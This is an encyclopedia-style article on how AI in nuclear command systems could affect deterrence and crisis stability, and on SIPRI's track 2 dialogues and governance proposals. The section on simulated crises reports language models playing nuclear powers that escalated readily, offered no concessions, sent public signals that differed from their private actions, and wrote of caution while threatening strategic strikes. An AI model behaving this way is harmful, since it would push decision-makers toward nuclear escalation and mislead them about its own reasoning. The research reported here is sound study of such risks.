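# Dialogue on AI and Nuclear Stability in the Euro-Atlantic and Asia

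## Nuclear deterrence, strategic stability and the place of AI

Dialogue on AI and nuclear stability is a field of diplomacy and policy research on the use of artificial intelligence in and around nuclear forces. It includes talks between governments, expert meetings, a United Nations resolution and proposals from research institutes. The aim is to keep AI from making nuclear-armed states more likely to strike early, misread a warning or build more weapons. Most of these states are in the Euro-Atlantic area (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France) or Asia (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea). Most of the discussion dates from the past ten years, but its vocabulary comes largely from the Cold War.

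### Deterrence and strategic stability

Nuclear deterrence works when a state refrains from a nuclear attack because it expects one in return. The threat holds only if the victim has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This capability depends less on the number of warheads than on how likely they are to survive. A state that keeps a hundred warheads at two known airfields could lose all of them in one raid, while a state with a few missiles on a submarine that nobody can find could still retaliate.

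States therefore hide their weapons at sea, move them around on trucks, or dig more silos than an attacker can easily hit. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the early adopters of missile submarines defended them as stabilizing because a surprise attack could hardly reach them. But these submarines can also cause alarm, because a missile fired from just off a country's coast can hit targets there much sooner than one fired from another continent. This makes them useful for counterforce, the targeting of an adversary's military forces, especially its nuclear weapons and the systems that command them.

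Strategic stability usually means a situation in which these fears stay in check. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) and to build up a nuclear force (arms-race stability).

Crisis stability fails when waiting seems more dangerous than attacking, and this can happen even if neither side wants a war. If a government comes to believe during a confrontation that its rival can locate nearly all of its mobile launchers, it has reason to launch its missiles before it loses them. The rival can anticipate this, which gives it reason to attack even sooner.

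Relations between China and the United States are a current example of how arms-race stability can fail in peacetime. China is enlarging its arsenal to counter what it sees as a growing threat from other military powers. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), US advocates of a larger force cite China's new deployments as a reason to put more warheads on American missiles.

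### From sensor to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack and carry decisions on nuclear use. Details are secret and differ between countries. The meaning of the term also varies. Su and colleagues point out that the US definition covers a whole infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision making and the direction and management of forces, while in China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems. The sequence below is simplified, but any state that wants to respond to a missile attack has to follow similar steps.

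Infrared satellites give the first warning of a missile launch by detecting the heat of the rocket's exhaust, and ground radars later track the objects in flight. Computers have processed these signals for decades because no human could watch the raw data. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, could sort real launches from background noise and combine readings from many more sensors. Su and colleagues think faster detection might give leaders more time, but they also see a risk of false alarms and missed attacks.

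In the next stage, assessment, officers judge whether the alarm is genuine and how large the attack is. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partially automated Oko warning system malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Software could help by estimating the likelihood of a real attack or by checking the alarm against other intelligence. But there have been very few nuclear crises, so such a system would have little data to learn from.

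Commanders then tell the head of state what is happening and what the options are. Military planners have long used computers to match weapons to targets. Newer decision-support systems, which gather, filter or rank information and options for a human decision-maker, could do much more of the briefing. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, fit most naturally at this stage because they can summarize reports and draft courses of action. Su and colleagues argue that the lack of crisis data pushes developers towards such models, and they report doubts about whether the models' advice would be sound under extreme pressure. Another concern is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

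The next step is the decision whether to launch, which in the United States the president alone makes. The popular image of AI in nuclear war, an algorithm that launches on its own, belongs to this step. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found this idea relatively easy to disavow, though they have made no formal commitments to renounce it.

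The last step is to transmit the order in code to crews in silos, submarines and aircraft, who check that it is authentic before they act. Much of the encryption and routing has long been automatic, and machine learning could help to steer messages around damaged links or detect an intruder on the network. The most far-reaching automation in the chain is also at this end. Decades before modern AI, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to get a launch order through to its missiles even if an attack had killed the leadership.

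Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI already contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems. They think it is used mainly for support work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces, rather than for targeting, crisis advice or launch authority. They describe this as an assumption, which is hard to confirm because of the secrecy around these systems.

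Some former officials expect AI to spread well beyond maintenance. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a recorded discussion, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the US State Department, says that calls for "no AI in NC3" are "profoundly wrong" because AI could greatly improve early warning and detection. He would keep AI out of the decision to use a weapon.

Many NC3 sensors and networks also serve conventional forces, and some missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Specialists call this entanglement. It means that an attack on one mission can look like an attack on the other. For instance, Russia has fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine with conventional warheads, but the missile can also carry nuclear ones, and a radar tracking it in flight cannot show which it has on board. An AI system trained on radar tracks would lack this information too.

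### Human control and launch on warning

Engineers and diplomats distinguish between having a human "in the loop" and "on the loop" of an automated process. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A ship's defensive gun has a human in the loop if an operator must approve each engagement, and a human on the loop if it fires at incoming missiles automatically unless the operator overrides it. The difference matters more as the process gets faster, because someone with only two seconds to intervene has little chance of doing so.

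Human control is the broader term in nuclear policy for the principle that people, not machines, decide on nuclear use. States disagree about which steps before that decision it covers. The United States took a wide view in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. According to the ChinaTalk discussion, the United States promised in the review to keep a human in the loop for any step "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" arguably extends the promise to warning and advice.

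A state that relies on launch on warning has little time at every step. This posture allows it to launch missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. It is attractive because silos cannot move, so a state that waits for the explosions may lose the missiles inside them. However, leaders must act on sensor data alone, within a missile flight time of roughly half an hour between continents and less from a nearby submarine.

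US departments prefer the term "launch under attack" and stress that several independent sensors must confirm the warning. Su and colleagues find the term misleading because the American missiles would still be launched before any enemy warhead had detonated. US officials have said that China may be moving towards the same posture, and cite its new silos as evidence. China is also developing an early-warning system, which the posture requires. Su and colleagues add that nobody has yet tied AI directly to these efforts, although several nuclear-armed states have explored using it for early warning.

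### Kinds of agreement and kinds of talks

Traditional arms control limits the number, type or location of a state's weapons. States normally verify compliance through inspections, exchanges of data and what treaties call national technical means, chiefly satellites and other remote sensors. A confidence-building measure is a more modest, usually voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Behavioural arms control restricts what forces do, regardless of which weapons a state owns, for example by requiring warships to keep a certain distance from one another.

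A traditional treaty on AI in early warning might prohibit a certain class of software in warning systems. Under a confidence-building measure, two governments might tell each other how they test the AI in their warning systems, or agree to telephone when it produces a strange result. Under a behavioural agreement, they might promise never to launch based on a machine's assessment alone.

Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 involves officials who speak for their governments and can commit them. Track 2 involves experts without official authority, such as academics and retired officers, who can test ideas that no minister would yet propose. Track 1.5 mixes the two, often with officials attending in a personal capacity. The unofficial formats can continue when a diplomatic dispute shuts down track 1, as one did in 2024, when China suspended its strategic stability talks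 with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. But a good proposal from unofficial talks may never reach anyone with the power to adopt it.

### The setting at the end of 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. Kristensen and Korda estimate that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia and the United States together hold around 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, while North Korea may have assembled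 around 60. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. These figures are getting harder to check because Britain stopped publishing the size of its arsenal in 2021, and France announced in March 2026 that it would do the same.

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. In force since 2011, it limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each, and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing US support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped sharing data, though by US assessments Russia never went far above the limits. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the numerical limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said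 this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently gave no formal answer before the treaty expired. No treaty has replaced it, leaving strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *The Aftermath*, calculates that both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading their existing missiles and bombers to capacity. It considers such a large increase highly unlikely. It is more immediately concerned that planners on both sides, with less information about each other, will rely on worst-case assumptions.

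Diplomacy has not filled the gap. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed document, and Perry World House doubts that a treaty model designed for two superpowers can be adapted to three. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 and endorsed the old formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Lotz (2026) reported in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that their declaration contained no reductions and no timetable for negotiations. It did promise a dialogue on nuclear risks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no basis for expecting talks soon. According to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), he also insisted that any such dialogue address everything that affects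 strategic stability, including new military technologies. On those terms the talks would cover military AI, but they have no date.

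## How AI could weaken deterrence, and what the evidence shows

AI could weaken deterrence in three ways. AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could produce false warnings or bad advice that people accept too readily. AI could also help a state find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, until the rival loses confidence that it could retaliate after a first strike. In conventional or cyber operations, AI could lead one side to damage systems that the other's nuclear forces depend on. In each case, the same technology could also reduce the danger. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, because the systems are secret and nuclear crises are rare.

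### Errors and automation bias in NC3

Suppose an infrared satellite picks up a heat source unlike anything in its software's training data. The software has to put it in some category and labels it a missile launch. Another program adds the label, with a high confidence score, to a summary for the duty officers. The officers have only a few minutes, and the system was right in every exercise they remember, so they pass the warning on. The head of state receives a warning that seems to be backed by both the software and several experienced officers, although the officers added almost no judgement of their own.

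*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 SIPRI paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, distinguishes decision-support systems that describe a situation from those that predict events or recommend a course of action. Even a system that only describes can nudge users towards escalation through its layout or wording, and users may overestimate a program that answers fluently. Officers often cannot see why a machine-learning system reached its conclusion, and even when they can, they may not have time to check the result.

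Chernavskikh and Palayer also expect such systems to be much better at some predictions than others. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the missile follows physical laws. It has far less information for inferring a rival's intentions, and deterrence depends on reading those correctly.

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe a real system. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, that a sensor detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the days without one. Over ten million days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 999 of them. On the remaining 9,999,000 days it would raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 999 of its 10,998 alarms would be real, or about 9 per cent.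 Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.0001 × 0.999) / (0.0001 × 0.999 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.091

Suppose commanders add a second sensor with the same error rates and treat an attack as confirmed only if both sensors raise an alarm. If the errors are independent, the second sensor will confirm 998 of the 999 real alarms but only about 10 of the 9,999 false ones, so about 99 per cent of double alarms will be real.

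That gain depends almost entirely on the errors on the two feeds being independent. If one AI model processes both feeds, it may make the same mistake on each, perhaps because a civilian rocket launch is unlike anything in its training data. If it repeats just one in ten of its false alarms on the other feed, about 1,000 false double alarms remain, and only half of all double alarms are real. If it repeats all of them, the share that are real falls back to 9 per cent, even though the officers see two sensors in agreement.

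The probability that an alarm signals a real attack also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a crisis, leaders might put the daily chance of an attack at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. A single alarm from the same sensor would then have about a 91 per cent chance of being real. If an AI system that estimates hostile intent has wrongly raised their initial estimate, leaders can reason correctly from the alarm and still reach the wrong conclusion.

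Stanislav Petrov faced roughly this problem in the Oko false alarm of 26 September 1983. The satellites reported one American missile and then four more, at a time of high tension. He later explained that he had dismissed the alarm because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, the ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and he did not fully trust such a new system. The cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite the case to show the value of human judgement, and argue that AI, at least for now, cannot exercise doubt. Still, a program could have applied two of Petrov's tests, the number of missiles and the radar check, though his distrust of the system would be harder to automate.

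Better software might have prevented the alarm. In the example above, cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise the chance that a single alarm is real from 9 to 50 per cent. Some Chinese scholars expect such benefits. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites an academic at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to decide, but armed forces that adopt AI to act faster may use up the extra minutes.

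A country's nuclear posture also affects how much time it has to discover an error. Russia and the United States have the least because they can launch on warning. France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, though China may be changing its practice.

### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines and mobile missile launchers are hard to find partly because satellites, drones and underwater sensors collect far more images and sound than analysts can go through. AI can pick out the few recordings that matter, combine them to track a target and send its position to a precision weapon. A state that believes its rival can find and hit most of its launchers no longer trusts its ability to retaliate after a first strike, which tempts it to fire early or build more weapons. It can also disperse the launchers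 or put them on higher alert, but either step may look like preparation for an attack.

A state's belief that a rival could use AI to threaten its retaliatory force is enough to weaken deterrence, even if the rival lacks that capability. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University made this argument in a 2018 report that Saalman summarizes. They wrote that AI could upset the balance between major powers by weakening the credibility of a country's retaliation, even without destroying its retaliatory force. They described Chinese and Russian concerns that the United States would learn to track mobile launchers, and a dilemma in which a state must either attack prematurely or lose the war.

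Some American analysts worry that AI and better sensors could expose US submarines. In a 2024 report for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, Christenson suggested exploring a road-mobile intercontinental missile in case that happens. Fear of a future capability had already led to a proposal for a new weapon, which is how arms-race stability erodes.

Public evidence of the capability is much weaker. According to Saalman, a Chinese satellite with onboard AI tracked the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in May 2022, but tracking a large surface ship does not prove that anyone can track a submerged submarine. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect key parts of technologically advanced states' second-strike forces to remain survivable in the near term. Even with good tracking, an attacker needs enough weapons to destroy targets that are hardened or far apart.

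The attacker also has to destroy nearly all of the launchers at once. Suppose, again for illustration only, that it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying any given mobile launcher. It would destroy an entire force of 12 launchers about 54 per cent of the time, but an entire force of 50 only about 8 per cent of the time. These figures assume that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of what happens to the others. A flaw in the camouflage that all of them use would make the odds worse for the defender.

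The pressure is therefore greatest on states with small and less varied arsenals, and Chernavskikh and Palayer name India, Pakistan and North Korea. They also think China is probably building up its arsenal partly because it doubts whether its deterrent could survive advanced US conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous.

AI can also help the side that is trying to hide its weapons. Chen and Zhu suggest that a state could use it to deceive an enemy's sensors, for instance with fabricated data, and they note that older methods such as stronger silos still work. They also think AI could help verify disarmament, and they expect better reconnaissance to give leaders more credible information about a rival they do not trust. Satellite images of a rival's missile trucks parked in their garages can calm a government during a crisis, but its targeting staff can use the same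 images to locate the trucks.

### Conventional and cyber operations that touch nuclear forces

Chen and Zhu's list of countermeasures includes attacking the enemy's detection devices. Such an attack could start the kind of escalation that worries specialists in entanglement. Suppose that early in a conventional war, one side uses AI to find a weakness in the network behind its rival's satellites, and disables several of them to hamper the rival's ships and aircraft. Those satellites also warn of nuclear attack, so the rival's commanders lose part of their warning system and have to ask whether a nuclear strike is about to follow. If they respond by preparing their own missiles, the first side may see this and suspect that a nuclear strike is coming. This is inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses a threshold that it did not know its opponent had.

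Such attacks were possible before AI. Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI will add to the risk chiefly if it leads either side to believe that one is likely to work. Entangled targets are common. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and it trains nuclear-capable stealth bombers to attack enemy ships with conventional weapons. The speed of an attack makes the problem worse, especially between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, which exchanged strikes in May 2025 and whose missiles would need only minutes to reach each other's territory.

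The war in Ukraine comes closest to a real test. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. However, Russia's revised 2024 nuclear doctrine puts more weight on air attacks, explicitly including drones, as possible grounds for nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer read this as a reaction to the growing number of drone incursions. So far, the war has affected Russia's declared nuclear policy more than its actions. It is an imperfect guide to a conflict between two nuclear powers, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and so its attack on the radar could not have been preparation for a nuclear strike of its own.

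AI could make these operations safer if it helped planners recognize and avoid targets with a nuclear role. But planners would first need to know which radars and satellites their opponent relies on for nuclear missions, and governments have good reasons not to publish a list. AI could also help defend nuclear networks by detecting intruders sooner.

### What China, India and the United States are known to use

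Saalman's survey gives some idea of how much of this technology militaries already have. It draws on official documents and on technical, media and industry reports, which vary in reliability. The table separates the uses, tests and purchases that these sources report from those that Saalman infers or considers possible.

| Country | Reported use, test or purchase | Inferred or possible use |
|---|---|---|
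| China | AI on the Jilin-1 observation satellite; a 2020 contract for an AI platform to detect cyber threats; DeepSeek's language models for non-combat military support | Guidance of the DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles; decision aids on H-6N and H-20 bombers |
| India | AI in the manufacture of nuclear-capable missiles; facial and voice recognition | Nuclear planning with language models and predictive software; nuclear roles for drones |
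| United States | Modelling and simulation for the warhead stockpile; drones that inspect B-52 bombers for maintenance; OpenAI's models at national laboratories | AI on the B-2 bomber; AI in Air Force NC3 equipment |

The survey's executive summary may give a stronger impression than its detailed chapter supports. In the summary, Saalman lists the DF-26 among the systems into which China has integrated AI-enabled functions, but in the chapter she writes only that AI pattern recognition would improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. She found no discussion of AI in connection with China's submarine-launched missiles and no explicit mention of it for the U.S. Trident II. She also notes that the guidance system of the U.S. Minuteman III does not learn or adapt as an AI system would.

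General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, gave the clearest official statement in March 2025. He told the Senate that the command "will use" AI and machine learning to speed up human decision-making, and described opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting them in the nuclear systems architecture. That wording suggests much of the adoption was still to come. He also repeated the US commitment to keep a human in the loop.

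India discloses the least about nuclear uses of AI. A 2022 report on military AI by its Department of Defence Production does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian officials have declined to discuss the subject with Saalman. The United States publishes far more than the other two countries, so its programmes will tend to look more advanced in a survey of open sources. None of the evidence shows that AI has authority over a launch in any of the three countries. The public record is too limited to support a conclusion either way about AI in early warning, its most consequential use.

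### Language models in simulated crises

China's armed forces have reportedly connected an experimental military AI system to commercial language models to prepare it for unpredictable human opponents. Western researchers have tested how language models lead fictional states through a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) summarizes two such experiments from 2024 before describing his own. In *Escalation risks from language models in military and diplomatic decision-making*, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models in a US–China crisis were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and easily swayed by the scenario's wording. (Chernavskikh and Palayer credit the comparison with humans to Rivera and colleagues, apparently by mistake.) One possible explanation is that the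 literature models learn from covers how wars escalate much more than how leaders pull back.

Payne, of King's College London, published his study in February 2026. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action that did not have to match it. Both sides moved simultaneously.

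The models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number, up to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but showed the models only a written description. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only the side whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took, a return to the starting line, made up 6.9 per cent of all actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

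Press accounts disagree about what the study's best-known figure, 95 per cent, measures. Payne uses it for two results. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts or demonstrations, in 95 per cent of games. He also reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95 per cent of games, meaning that at least one side reached level 450 on his scale. But the scale puts a threat of strategic nuclear attack at 850, well above the actual use of tactical weapons, so a game could apparently be counted as tactical nuclear use because of a threat alone.

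Full strategic war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. According to Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level both times (725 and 950), and a simulated accident then escalated the conflict to full strategic war. Some of Payne's footnotes, however, describe these escalations as the model's own choices.

Payne's most striking result is that GPT-5.2 was far more likely to escalate past the 450 mark when a game had a deadline. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. GPT-5.2 passed the mark in only 17 per cent of its open-ended games and lost all of those it played against other models. With a deadline, it passed the mark every time and won 75 per cent of its games, partly because its opponents had come to expect restraint. Payne suspects that training with human feedback, which rewards cautious answers, gave the model a high threshold for escalation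 but no absolute limit, though he says he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI.

The transcripts also complicate the idea that AI cannot doubt. In one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", which a reader might have taken as a sign of caution, but in the same turn it escalated to the level of a strategic nuclear threat.

These results do not show how a real command system would behave. Payne used artificial states and victory conditions, and in at least some prompts he told the model that its opportunity might not come again. The models acted as leaders, whereas a model in a real command system would more plausibly advise one, with officers and officials between its output and any weapon. Payne put no human players through the same games, so there is no way to know how often people would have made the same choices. The sample is also small, and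 because the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the story.

The games are more useful for learning how to test an AI adviser. A model that seems restrained in trials with no deadline may recommend something quite different when time is short. Responding to a report of incoming missiles always involves a deadline, so trials without one would miss the case that matters most.

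### The sceptical case

A sceptic can accept most of these findings and still think that the danger of an algorithm starting a war by itself gets too much attention. Political leaders have good reason to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. Chernavskikh and Palayer count just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states as having explicitly said they intend to maintain human control over that decision, and Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. On this view, the focus on algorithms draws attention from likelier troubles, such as a conventional strike on a dual-use radar, and lets governments take credit for renouncing something they never wanted.

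The claim about delegation is probably right for now, but less certain than it sounds. A government that fears losing its leadership in a first strike has a motive to automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with Perimeter. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which Payne cites, suggest that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system backs them, because humans then have less control. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Progress in tracking submarines and mobile missiles would strengthen all of these incentives to automate.

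A person can make the final decision and still have little influence on the outcome. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that AI affects escalation mainly by undermining the conditions in which people can exercise judgement, rather than by removing people from decisions. A president with ten minutes to decide, for example, may see only the reports that software selected and the options it ranked first. Sceptics can fairly answer that presidents have always depended on summaries and been short of time. The public evidence does not show that AI has made this worse in any real command system, and the argument that it will rests mainly on simulations and experience with older automation.

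The number of people who must agree to a launch also varies by country. In the United States, Russia and France, one leader can decide alone, while China may require a collective decision. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest that several layers of human authorization could catch both technical failures and errors of judgement. But if the officials have all read the same AI-generated summary, their checks are not independent, just as the two sensors in the false-alarm example were not.

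## SIPRI's regional dialogues and proposals

SIPRI brought together experts from rival nuclear states to compare their fears about AI before most of their governments had taken a position. The two-year project, which ended in June 2020, had a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. It held regional track 2 workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka and a transregional one in New York, for AI specialists, scholars, and practitioners of arms control and nuclear strategy. Participants and authors came from every nuclear-armed state except North Korea.

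SIPRI published their essays in three volumes. The first, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), edited by Vincent Boulanin, presents the views of 14 experts from the Euro-Atlantic area. Lora Saalman edited the East Asian volume (October 2019) and Petr Topychkanov the South Asian one (April 2020). The three editors then wrote the final report with two colleagues.

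That report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), starts from the hypothesis that military AI will affect some regions differently from others. It criticizes much of the earlier literature as abstract and centred on the West. It concludes that AI is most likely to be destabilizing where it widens an existing gap between two nuclear-armed states. Where their forces are already roughly equal, AI could make both sides more willing to accept that each is vulnerable to the other. By the same logic, a weaker state that used AI to improve its nuclear forces might make the relationship more stable, although its stronger rival would probably disagree.

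### What experts in each region feared

In the Euro-Atlantic discussions, participants worried most about uncrewed underwater vehicles. Russia and the United States keep nuclear forces on alert, and sensors work poorly at sea, which makes it hard to identify a vehicle or to signal what it is doing. In one participant's scenario, detectors near Murmansk, a major Russian naval base, pick up an unknown object that could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo. Russia puts its naval and aviation forces on high alert. American sensors detect this, and US forces also go on high alert. But the object belongs to a US ally without nuclear weapons, which has lost control of an underwater sensor vehicle and told nobody. Boulanin and colleagues consider this a remote possibility, but it shows how a state with no nuclear weapons could set off a nuclear alert.

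Two essays in the Euro-Atlantic volume are relevant to dealing with such accidents. Borrie examined Cold War automation, and the final report cites him as advising that early-warning systems be kept separate from launch systems, with people as the only link between them. Kaspersen and King argued that governments could not deal with the technical risks alone, because private companies had created much of the technology.

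America's alliances complicate the problem in East Asia. A Chinese military expert said at a track 1.5 meeting in 2015 that China would treat it as an act of war if Japan intercepted a Chinese ballistic missile on behalf of the United States. An automated missile defence could therefore draw a third country into a crisis within minutes. Another concern was that North Korea, unable to compete in AI or conventional weapons, would rely more on its nuclear arsenal. Several participants found it more plausible for a weak state to use nuclear weapons to offset its inferiority than for any state to launch a first strike because an algorithm predicted an attack. A Russian expert pointed out that such an algorithm would have no real cases to learn from.

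The East Asian contributors also had their own interests. Hwang and Kim wrote about the environmental impact of nuclear-powered autonomous weapons, and Nishida about what machine learning means for arms control. The best evidence that uncrewed vehicles can calm a dispute also comes from East Asia. China seized a US underwater drone in December 2016 and returned it about a week later, without serious damage to relations. Seizing a crewed submarine would have been far more dangerous.

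Indian and Pakistani participants were particularly worried about deception by outsiders. A third party might use AI to forge a video of a leader, feed false data to a warning system or make it look as though a country had put its nuclear forces on alert. Boulanin and colleagues mention Jaish-e-Mohammed, an armed group with a reported interest in keeping India and Pakistan hostile. Participants from both countries feared that some nuclear-armed states would be less prepared than others for such campaigns, and that a forgery could cause a crisis if even one state believed it. Others doubted that an armed group would make the effort when it had simpler ways to cause a crisis.

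The doubters' point about cost is weaker now that convincing fakes are cheap to make. Su and colleagues note that deepfakes circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, but they give no example of one that misled a nuclear decision-maker.

These regional differences are matters of emphasis. Some fears, such as losing a second-strike capability, came up in every region, and the final report identifies few of the workshop speakers.

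### What SIPRI recommended in 2020

Boulanin and colleagues proposed four kinds of measure: raising awareness, increasing transparency, working together on shared problems, and agreeing on limits. States could take them in sequence or in parallel.

The first two require little of governments. Officials and experts would develop a common vocabulary, and states would publish their AI strategies and guidance on testing. They would also disclose in general terms what military AI research they fund and how AI fits into their nuclear modernization plans. Each would name a contact point for military AI policy, because responsibility is usually scattered across ministries and foreign officials do not know whom to call. States would also announce harmless activities that might look threatening, such as a seabed survey by autonomous vehicles.

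Joint research was the most ambitious recommendation short of a treaty. Nobody had a reliable way to test whether a machine-learning system was safe enough for nuclear use, and Boulanin and colleagues reasoned that rivals shared an interest in finding one. They suggested working together on testing, on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and, with less confidence, on friend-or-foe identification for underwater systems. Such a system might have ended the Murmansk scenario early by letting the stray vehicle identify itself. But navies hide many of their underwater vehicles on purpose and would not want them to answer a rival's signal.

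SIPRI also hoped to use AI for arms control, mainly by applying machine learning to verification. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, the press release for its report, lists joint exploration of this idea among the report's three main proposals, alongside work on AI safety and limits on AI in nuclear forces.

Some of the report's most useful advice is about engineering changes a state could make alone. It recommends that warning systems cross-check results from different kinds of sensor and from several algorithms trained on different data, which directly addresses the problem of correlated errors. The report also cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Patriot air-defence system fired on friendly forces despite human supervision. It recommends better training, and displays that give operators enough information to question the machine's output.

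SIPRI considered two kinds of agreed limits, one on what states build and the other on how they use it. Most workshop participants thought a general limit on developing military AI was neither feasible nor desirable, since the technology changes quickly and has so many uses. They also thought it was too early for a new treaty. But all of them were uncomfortable with a fully automated nuclear command-and-control system, which they considered morally wrong and likely to increase the risk of accidental war.

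Boulanin and colleagues therefore thought an international legal ban on such systems was conceivable. Inspectors would have to read the code to check compliance, which no nuclear-armed state was likely to allow. The ban might have to lack a verification protocol, as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention does.

Limits on use could take more forms. States could require human control over launch decisions. They could also keep autonomous reconnaissance vehicles out of certain areas or limit how long they stay there, and forbid particular missions, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems.

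The authors also endorsed two older ideas, that every nuclear-armed state promise not to use nuclear weapons first and that Russia and the United States take their missiles off high alert. They admitted that neither was likely, and some Russian and American workshop participants did not agree that a universal no-first-use promise would be good for stability.

### Shared dangers and a declaration on human control

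SIPRI returned to the subject in 2025, with funding from the German Federal Foreign Office. In March, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) suggested two tiers of regulation. All nuclear-armed states would commit to a general principle of human control, and more detailed rules would set red lines for AI in particular command or delivery systems. Governments could revise the rules as the technology changed without changing the principle. Diplomats have discussed a similar two-tier approach to autonomous conventional weapons, which would ban some types and restrict the rest.

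In their October report, Su and colleagues expanded this approach into a longer list of options. Nuclear-armed states would first identify, bilaterally or in larger groups, which attributes of AI systems they find destabilizing. They would then work out how each danger might appear in warning, planning or communications. A study under the Conference on Disarmament or the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, could collect governments' views.

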